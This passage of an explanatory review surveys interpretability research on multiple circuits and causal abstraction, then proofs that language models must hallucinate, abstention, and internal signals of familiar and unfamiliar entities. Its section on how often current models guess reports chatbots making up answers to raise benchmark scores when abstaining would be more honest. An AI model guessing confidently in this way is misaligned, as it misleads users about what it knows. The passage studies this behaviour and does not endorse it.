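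### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour by itself seems to explain that behaviour better than a list of the neurons that matter to it. The standard objection is that other circuits may reproduce it too.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, more than 45,000 in total.

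One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if "on" means above 0.5, and AND if "on" means above 1.5.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. They tested each match causally, by replacing an intermediate value with the one from another input and checking whether the network's output changed just as the algorithm's would. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

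The problem got worse in larger networks. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one.

Some of this excess comes from requiring every neuron to be a yes-or-no gate. The neuron in the example above is most naturally described as counting the ones, and OR and AND each describe only part of that count. But that requirement doesn't account for the 85 circuits. The problem also occurs outside XOR. The last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

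#### Language models

Pretrained language models can also have more than one circuit for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that each got every example of the name task right on its own. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. The search penalized overlap, but even when it was run twenty times without the penalty, only 20 of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all twenty.

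Yavuz's second experiment used two-step riddles, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. A model must first work out that the film's main character is Simba. Yavuz took activations from a simple question about the main character and patched them into 12 neurons while a model answered the riddle. Three small models from different families then preferred "Simba". Across all the riddles, patching the 12 neurons changed the answer in this way in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the change alone. So it would often be too strong to say "these 12 neurons are responsible", although patching them did change the answer.

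Different circuits inside a network may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave a copying task to five models from Pythia, a family of open research models. They varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

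Chen and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this, since just 11 connections common to their circuits were enough for over 90% accuracy on the name task. However, they reject an essential core because, after splitting the task into its two sentence patterns, they could find good circuits for each without the most important connections. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite of Makou and colleagues' result, finding that circuits produced by varying seven defensible choices in the analysis were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers evidently have to test in each case whether two circuits do the same thing. They also have to choose their examples carefully, because swapping them for equivalent ones can give a substantially different circuit (*Certified Circuits*, 2026).

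Stricter requirements seem to make circuits overlap more. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of just producing the right name, the smallest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6.4% to 34%. They suspect this is because the circuits must keep connections unrelated to the task, so the improvement may be less impressive than it looks.

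*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence when more than one does. That will often be enough for assessing a theorem. We may not need to know which neurons produce Claude's apology if every circuit that could produce it starts from the model not recognizing a name, but we do need to know if half of those circuits start from the phrasing of the question.

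### Matching any network to any algorithm

So far the explanations have had to be fairly simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without that restriction.

Causal abstraction is a popular definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. A researcher starts with an algorithm that has intermediate steps, such as "work out which name is repeated". She then looks for an alignment map, a reversible translation between the network's activations and a new set of variables, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's intermediate values. To test the map, she replaces one of these values with the value from another input and checks whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The proportion of outputs that match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

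Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect alignment map always exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be fitted to the order of the network's layers.
- The network performs the task correctly.

If no layer loses information, each input produces a unique activation. A complicated enough map can use this activation to identify the input, look up the value the algorithm should have at that point, and select an activation that leads to the required output. Because the map can carry out the algorithm itself, a perfect score is not evidence that the network does.

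In the experiments, the problem extended beyond the cases the theorem covers. The two smallest Pythia models tested can't do the name task, which breaks the theorem's last assumption, but the researchers could still align them with an algorithm for it. With random weights, models of every size gave perfect alignment scores. A larger model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training started.

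One response is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not do elaborate calculations with them. In the larger model, scores with linear maps rose roughly in step with its ability, as one would hope. But restricting the maps this way assumes that networks store information linearly, which isn't always true. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear results are more trustworthy. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In its experiments, a more flexible kind of map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

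From the evidence so far, I think the most useful response is to test the map on inputs where memorization alone would fail.

Sutter and colleagues' map for the name task scored badly on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

### Predicting new behaviour

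Making correct predictions about new inputs is a harder test of an account than fitting old ones, but the new inputs may closely resemble the old. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on unseen sentences as long as the names were familiar. Yavuz's groups of neurons still had their effect on rephrased versions of the same riddle, but had much weaker effects on other riddles. A researcher should therefore choose new inputs for which rival accounts make different predictions.

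*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides a good example and another warning about inspecting parts of a network. The study trained small transformers on sequences of brackets, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not, with a limit on how deeply the brackets could nest. The textbook method is to add each opening bracket to a stack and remove the top one when its partner arrives. If a transformer did this, we might expect its attention to focus on the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

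The trained networks were at least 97% accurate, but most showed no such pattern. Wen and colleagues measured how much attention differed between networks that started from different random weights. The average difference was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on the design, compared with 2.85 for random attention patterns. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task while paying equal attention to every earlier position, if the contributions of matching brackets cancel out. After "([]", for example, the square brackets cancel and only the round bracket affects the prediction.

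Looking at a single weight matrix is no safer, since two transformers that behave differently can provably have the same matrix in the place a researcher inspects. The paper that proves this criticises methods that examine one part at a time, and it states that this criticism doesn't contradict efforts to understand whole circuits.

Wen and colleagues proved that, in two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, matching pairs must cancel exactly for the model to make the best possible predictions at every length. They therefore predicted that networks with worse cancellation would do worse on long sequences, and tested this on sequences about 16 times as long as those in training.

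Next they added a training penalty that applied whenever putting matched brackets in front of a sequence changed the networks' predictions. Cancellation improved, and so did accuracy on long sequences. This supports their account, but not decisively, because the penalty acted on the networks' outputs. It may have led the networks to ignore matched brackets in some other way, with better cancellation as a side effect.

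### When failure to find something counts

One confirmed mechanism is enough to show that a network can work that way. Wen and colleagues' transformer handled brackets with uniform attention, so the task doesn't require attention to work like a stack. A method that also finds the mechanism in random networks can't confirm it. But even a confirmed mechanism shows only what one network does, because networks can learn different algorithms even for a task as simple as modular addition, which is addition on a clock face.

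Failing to find a mechanism is usually much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues identified three connections in GPT-2 that could do the name task by themselves with 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who tested the connections only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

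A linear probe or alignment map may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, but a probe or map powerful enough to find every such form may also find things that aren't there.

A failed search for a component is stronger evidence that the component is absent if the method would probably have found it. In a hypothetical example, a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model contains a certain component, and her method never gives false alarms. An unsuccessful search should lower her estimate to about 41% if the method finds 30% of such components, and to about 5% if it finds 95% of them.

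Checking every possibility within stated limits is one way to make a search more likely to succeed, or at least to know how good it is. Yavuz tested patches to all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons, and in four cases no patch changed the answer. This is conclusive for those neurons and that kind of patch, but not for the whole model. Even a shortlist of 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ subsets, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general.

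When researchers can't search a network completely, they can test their method on a network that they know contains what they are looking for. Makou and colleagues did this before relying on their failure to find separate computations for rare and common tokens. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and used ablations to confirm that six of them relied on different components for the two rules. Their circuit analysis detected the difference in these models. They also calculated that, in the Pythia models, their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but could have missed anything smaller. They make no claim about differences between token positions or between features inside a component, because they didn't test for them.

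When a theorem proves that a property is necessary, finding that a model lacks it is also informative. If matching brackets don't cancel in a transformer covered by Wen and colleagues' theorem, that model can't make the best predictions at every length, whatever other mechanisms it has. For some small networks, researchers can derive a proof about the model's behaviour directly from its weights.

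## Proofs that language models must hallucinate

The best-known proofs about hallucination start from how often facts appear in the training text and the probabilities a model assigns to possible statements. We need their full premises to judge whether they apply to a real model.

### The premises of the first proof

Kalai and Vempala assume that each training document contains at most one factoid, and that any factoid it contains is true. They also assume that the n training documents are drawn independently from one unchanging source, and that the set of possible factoids is large but finite. They define a model's hallucination rate as the probability that it produces a false factoid without a prompt.

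Most of these simplifications make the model's task easier, since errors in the training text or a misleading prompt should only add to its mistakes. The limit of one factoid per document may be an exception, because Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models might hallucinate less if documents contained several facts.

The proof assumes that factoids are sparse and regular. Sparsity means that false factoids greatly outnumber true ones. This is plausible for lunches, because someone who ate one lunch on Tuesday did not eat thousands of others. Regularity means that, given the training text, all factoids missing from it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. Someone who orders the same sandwich every day breaks this premise, because a learner could work out what they ate on days the text doesn't mention. A weaker version of the theorem lets some unseen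 factoids be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. Kalai and Vempala exclude anything that follows from rules, such as 572 < 120523, and see no statistical reason for a model to get such things wrong.

The theorem also involves calibration, which needs an exact definition here. Put all the factoids to which the model gives the same probability into one group. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average frequency of the group's factoids in the source. Here is a small example:

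| Factoid | Frequency in the source | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B (true) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C (true) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D (false) | 0 | 0.1 |

A and B have an average frequency of 0.4, and C and D have an average of 0.1. Miscalibration is the amount of probability that would have to be moved for the model to match these group averages, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The model matches them already, so it is perfectly calibrated, yet it states a falsehood 10% of the time. A model that copied the source's frequencies exactly would also be calibrated and would never hallucinate. The theorem allows for such a model but shows that an algorithm is very unlikely to find it from a limited sample.

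This definition concerns pieces of information rather than words. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are well calibrated about words but mostly produce gibberish. Kalai and Vempala admit that their version of calibration is computationally intractable to measure for many models, so it is hard to check a claim that the theorem applies to a given model.

### From facts seen once to facts never seen

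The proof uses an idea of Alan Turing's that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose that ten documents state one fact each, and that fact A appears five times, B three times, and C and D once each. If a document picked at random had arrived last, the chance that its fact was new would be 2 in 10, because only C and D appear in a single document. This share, called the singleton rate, estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next document from the source will state a fact absent from the sample. The estimate's error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of documents in the sample.

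C and D make up half of the distinct facts but only a fifth of the documents. The theorem uses the share of documents. Kalai and colleagues do not make this distinction clear in *Nature* when they say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The rest of the argument has three steps:

1. The source gives the unseen facts a total probability close to the singleton rate.
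2. A calibrated model gives unseen factoids about as much probability as the source does. Some of its groups may mix seen and unseen factoids, but there are so many unseen ones, each with such a tiny expected frequency, that the averaging moves very little probability.
3. Regularity means that the model can't favour the true factoids among the unseen ones, and sparsity means that nearly all the unseen ones are false. Nearly all of this probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

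The result is a minimum that holds with at least 99% probability for any training algorithm:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids ÷ false factoids) − 7/√n

The theorem also applies to badly calibrated models, but it sets a lower minimum hallucination rate for them, or none at all.

The factor of 300 comes from turning a statement about averages into one that holds 99% of the time. It hardly matters for lunches, because there are so many false combinations. But each person has only 364 wrong birthdays, and 300 ÷ 364 is about 0.82, so the formula gives no minimum for birthdays unless more than 82% of the training documents are singletons.

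Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody could prove a much higher minimum. They describe an algorithm that memorizes the observed facts and spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over everything else. The algorithm would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

The theorem applies separately to each kind of fact, and it doesn't account for some famous hallucinations, such as the references to books and articles that chatbots have often invented. Most publications appear many times in a large corpus, on publishers' pages and in writers' lists of their work, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes for these errors, such as a model's limited capacity. Someone who cites the theorem to explain a lawyer's fictitious court cases would first have to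 show that most real cases of the relevant kind appear only once in the training data.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and may abstain. They started with an easier task, in which a program sees a statement and has to judge whether it is valid. Half of the statements come from the training source, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as judged valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements and δ for a kind of miscalibration, they proved that:

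error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

A model can misjudge in two ways. If it accepts an error as valid, it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error has a probability of only 1/(2|E|) in the judging task, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. If a model with a small δ rejects valid statements that make up, say, 20% of the source, it also has about 20% of its own probability below the threshold. The valid statements there have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest is on errors.

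When the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can only guess whether a given date is correct. The proof treats the correct date as if someone had drawn it at random after training, which changes nothing because the model never saw it. On average the model misjudges half of these cases, and doubling that half gives the whole missing mass.

To get an exact bound, Kalai and colleagues assume that every question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. The training text sometimes gives this answer and sometimes says "I don't know". Then, with at least 99% probability:

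err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the probability of a wrong answer when questions arrive as often as they do in the training text.
- sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples that give the only answer to their question.
- |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the smallest such number.
- N is the number of training examples.

For birthdays, 2/364 is about 0.005, so the gap that ruined the earlier bound has almost gone. If the singleton rate is 0.20, the minimum depends on N as follows:

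| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 − δ |

If the questions are all about birthdays, N counts statements about birthdays, not every document in the corpus. Trillions of words of training data might contain too few of these statements for the bound to give any minimum hallucination rate.

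Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm with δ = 0 whose error rate is at most about 0.201 for 100 million examples. The lowest error rate a calibrated learner can reach in this setting is therefore between about 0.18 and 0.20. For a model that isn't calibrated, the lowest possible rate depends on δ.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

The model gives some responses a probability above the threshold, which is 1/364 in the birthday case. δ is the difference between how often the model produces these responses and how often the source does. If they make up 75% of the model's output and 70% of the source's text, δ is 0.05.

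Pretraining lowers the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, as described earlier. Suppose we multiply all the above-threshold probabilities by a number s, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. Apart from a constant, the loss is now

−0.70 × log s + log(0.25 + 0.75 × s)

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is −0.70 + 0.75 = 0.05, which equals δ. The slope is positive, so making s slightly smaller than 1 would lower the loss. A model with a sizeable δ can thus be improved easily, and training should find this adjustment if the network is flexible enough to make it. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect δ to be small after pretraining.

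This argument would fail if training stopped far from a minimum of the loss, or if the network couldn't make the adjustment. But researchers can measure δ without examining the network's internals, by comparing the share of training examples above the threshold with the share of the model's own outputs above it. A small δ is a much weaker requirement than full calibration, because it involves only one threshold. Even a model that gives every response the same probability has a δ of zero.

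Post-training has other aims, such as earning rewards for good answers, and nothing in them keeps δ small.

### How abstention escapes the bound

A model makes no errors if it responds exactly as the source does to every question whose answer it has seen, and says "I don't know" to every other question. The source sometimes gives the right answer to an unseen question, but this model gives that answer a probability of zero, which is below the threshold. The total probability of these answers in the source is the missing mass. Their total probability in the model is zero, so the model's δ equals the missing mass, which is about 0.20 in the example. Subtracting this from a singleton rate of 0.20 leaves a minimum of zero.

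Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do something similar when it apologizes for not knowing Michael Batkin's sport. If it did so reliably, it would be poorly calibrated in this sense, and the theorem would not set a minimum hallucination rate for it. Its abstentions would then be evidence against the model's calibration rather than against the proof.

Kalai and colleagues mention an even simpler model that never hallucinates. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Such a model avoids errors because it isn't built to match the source, as pretraining aims to do, so it would be very poor at predicting what people write.

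### Two meanings of "inevitable"

The researchers who proved these theorems have made seemingly contradictory statements about whether hallucinations are inevitable. In OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues call that idea a misconception, because models can abstain when uncertain. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote that paper and the 2024 one, said in November 2026 that hallucinations are inevitable.

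Both statements can summarize the same inequality. For the birthday example with 100 million training examples, we can write it as:

error rate + δ ≥ 0.18

Errors are inevitable if δ has to stay near zero because we want a model that matches its training text, but not if δ may rise to 0.18 or more. OpenAI's statement is more useful to someone choosing a chatbot, since a chatbot doesn't have to be calibrated in this sense. Vempala's is a fair description of pretraining. Neither is a good summary on its own, because each leaves out what happens to δ.

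In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli use a different definition of hallucination, which covers any mismatch between a model's answer and the correct one. Even "I don't know" counts if the question has another answer. Their proof uses computability theory, the branch of mathematics that includes Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

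The core of the argument is an invented world in which every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. We list all the models as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and list all possible questions in the same way. In the invented world, the correct answer to question 1 differs from M₁'s answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from those of M₁ and M₂, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong about the question with its own number and every question after it. More data or a better architecture can't help, because any resulting model is already in the list.

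Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They accept the result but prove that, with enough good training data, the probability that the model answers a question wrongly can be made as small as one likes. Both results can hold because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from number 30 onwards would then make about two errors per billion questions asked.

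Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the computability proof can't explain the hallucinations people actually see. They seem to be right, because the proof gives no error rate and uses a world designed to defeat every model in the list. But their own result doesn't show that current training data are good or plentiful enough. It also doesn't conflict with Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which is about limited data, where a substantial missing mass remains.

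### Tests with known data

Nobody outside the large laboratories can count the singletons in a commercial model's training text, so Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns made their own data for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records were repeated. Over that range, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

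At the top of this range, the theorem's minimum hallucination rate for a calibrated model would be close to 100%, so the observed 50% is possible only if miscalibration was large. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. They report that the exact relationship differed between models, and they treat the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect.

These results fit the theorem, but they are weak evidence that the models erred for the reason it gives. A bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so it can easily combine one drama with the release date of another, an error caused by the model rather than by a gap in the data. Models that used more of the preceding text memorized better and hallucinated less.

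Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned larger models on invented biographies and tried to lower hallucination by making calibration worse. In one experiment with the transformer T5-Small, 27.65% of the training examples were singletons. Near the end of training, they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after the change, but it kept improving in a model trained without the repetition.

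The effect of repetition depended on its timing, which the theorem doesn't predict. In two versions of GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucination, whereas repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. The theorem's minimum hallucination rate falls as miscalibration rises, which allows a model to hallucinate less but doesn't guarantee that it will. Explaining why the two designs responded differently would require evidence about how they learned, which the theorem can't provide.

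### New statements that are true

Giving up calibration does not prevent a model from hallucinating if it keeps producing new statements. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces something absent from its training data. Since all the training statements are true, a model with an innovation rate of zero never hallucinates.

They also proved, without assuming calibration, that the reverse nearly holds. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. Given sparsity and the first half of regularity (that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true), any unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|. If the model can produce even one unseen statement, its hallucination rate is nonzero with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

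There is also a bound on the rate. With probability at least 1 − γ:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γ|U|))

For example, if K/|U| is one in a million and γ is 1%, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. More training data can't prevent this if the model still produces new statements. The model can still safely abstain as long as "I don't know" appears in the training text, because then it isn't a new statement.

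Das and Srivastava also tested simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of the models' output that was new closely tracked the share that a human and four language models judged not to be reviews. We would expect this of models that often produce nonsense. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models.

In this framework, a true statement is one that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on text from Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is correct. A correct new proof would count as a hallucination, which would be a strange way to describe it.

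*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) defines a discovery as a statement that is true and absent from the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's premises, the expected total probability that a model gives to discoveries can't exceed the chance that a given unseen statement is true. Sparsity makes that chance almost zero, so under these premises a model trained by any learning algorithm would almost never make a discovery.

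Yet AI systems do make discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, that Claude Fable 5 helped to find in July 2026. We can say with some confidence that the premise that fails here is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It fails in subjects where known results make some new claims more plausible than others. Poor calibration can't explain the discovery, because the step that excludes discovery doesn't use calibration. The sparsity premise also seems to hold, since false mathematical claims are easy to produce in any quantity.

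This doesn't refute the theorem, which Kalai and Vempala restricted to arbitrary facts, excluding those that follow from rules. But Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that discoveries don't fit neatly into either class, because scientists often make them by guessing well from incomplete evidence. The theorem therefore applies better to facts like birthdays than to discoveries in chemistry. If a network has internal signals that separate true from false statements it has never seen, those signals would be evidence against regularity for those statements.

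#### A frontier of plausible guesses

Uzunoglu and colleagues assume regularity only outside a frontier, a set of unseen statements that each have a chance between α and β of being true. When a model generates statements from the frontier, its expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations must be between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each statement has a 20% to 50% chance of being true, the model is expected to make between one and four false claims for each true one.

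With further assumptions, they also prove upper and lower limits on discovery. Both limits rise with the singleton rate if calibration error and the other terms stay fixed. As with hallucination, many singletons mean that much of the source remains unseen, and a calibrated model will give probability to what it hasn't seen. Some of that probability can now go to true statements.

In the main experiments, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They trained the models on materials from the November 2024 version of a database and tested whether they could produce the exact formulas of materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Both models made more discoveries as the researchers raised the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once.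 The same happened when the models had to predict changes to DNA sequences. On held-out materials from the 2024 database, gpt-oss-20b also hallucinated more as it discovered more.

Data with more singletons might also be more varied, which could explain the increase in discovery. To test this, the researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that all used the same 5,000 combinations of elements but had different numbers of singletons. Discovery still increased with the number of singletons. When they trained on the same data for three or five passes instead of one, calibration error grew with the singleton rate and the relationship between singletons and discovery disappeared, as their lower limit suggests it could.

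The experiments are good evidence that rare examples help models discover things, at least in these two fields. They test the theory less directly, because a singleton in the chemistry experiment is a combination of elements, not a formula, and in the genetics experiment it is a sequence without close relatives in the data. Uzunoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, so nobody can yet compare the predicted limits with the number of discoveries in a real project.

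### How often current models guess

Chatbots still guess, even though abstaining would let them escape the bound. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

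For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors on 4,326 factual questions but also reduced accuracy, which ordinary tests measure. When the question stated a penalty for errors, the remedy improved every model's score. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was three points or more, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that ordinary scoring discourages developers from using a helpful remedy, but it doesn't establish that scoring made these models guess in the first place.

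Newer models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

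The figure that the firm calls the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so it differs from the error rate in the theorems. Suppose one model knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another knows 30% and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. The first gives wrong answers to 5.9% of all questions and the second to 7.7%, although the first has a much higher hallucination rate. A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly.

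We also can't compare these figures with a minimum from the theorems, because the models are post-trained, the test's questions don't appear with the same frequency as in the training text, and no one has published a singleton rate for them. The figures are more informative about abstention. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% means that it declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer correctly, which supports OpenAI's claim that models can abstain when uncertain. Another model, released at almost the same time, had a rate of 59%, so it usually didn't decline such questions.

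## What networks show about knowing and not knowing

A model can avoid the minimum error rate by abstaining, but to be useful it has to abstain on the questions it can't answer and still answer the rest. Something inside it must therefore differ between the two kinds of question. Researchers have found several such differences, and whether they conflict with the proofs depends on what they distinguish.

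Suppose the training text gives Ana's birthday but not Ben's. If some internal signal is stronger for Ana than for Ben, the model can answer about Ana and decline to answer about Ben. This seen-before signal is consistent with the proofs. A truth signal would be stronger for Ben's real birthday than for the 364 wrong dates, even though his birthday appears nowhere in the training text.

A truth signal for unseen birthdays would contradict the regularity premise, under which all unseen statements of a kind are equally likely to be true, given the training text. A network's weights come from its training text and some random numbers. If the premise holds, anything computed from those weights can favour Ben's real birthday only by luck.

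A researcher looking for a truth signal would need facts that she knows are absent from the training text. She could pair each true statement with a false one and check whether the signal identifies the true one. With 1,000 pairs, guessing would give about 500 correct choices, and rarely more than 550. None of the studies below ran this test, so we must infer from their designs which kind of signal they found.

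### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied three open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts, such as a film's director, about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

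They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse. They ranked each feature by its worst result across the four types of entity, to avoid features that worked for only one type, such as films. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*.

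The researchers tested whether these features affect abstention by steering the chat versions of the models on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, and removing that direction from its weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced abstention slightly, and in one case the model made up an answer about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama the "known" feature didn't reduce abstention at all.

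The features also affected how the models retrieve facts. Some attention heads, the units that move information between positions, copy facts about a name to the position where the answer appears. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B reduced the heads' attention even to known names.

"Known" in this study means that the model answered correctly, which isn't the same as having seen the name in training. A more direct test used 283 songs released after August 2024, which Ferrando and colleagues give as the models' knowledge cutoff:

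| Share of new songs on which | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the "unknown" feature was active | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the "known" feature was active | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The pattern is what we would expect from an imperfect signal of whether something appeared in the training text. In the Gemma models, the "unknown" feature missed almost half of the new songs. The researchers acknowledge that some of the titles may have been in the training text anyway.

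The features probably do not just respond to how predictable a word is. Famous names are easier to predict, but on ordinary web text the correlation between the features and the probability of the word was never above 0.07.

The autoencoders for Gemma were trained on the base model, so the signal existed before chat training. This doesn't count against the base model's calibration, because a model can contain the signal without abstaining. Post-training can connect the signal to "I don't know", so that the bound no longer applies to the model. The finding doesn't affect the regularity premise, because the features respond to the name, not to any proposed answer.

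Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, that predicted wrong answers. Its AUROC was 73.2%, meaning that it correctly ranks a random pair of one wrong and one right answer about 73% of the time (50% is chance). In web text, it was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", in a report about the cause of a fire. The researchers measured the feature before the model began to answer, so it can indicate that an error is likely but not which answer is true.

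### Declining by default

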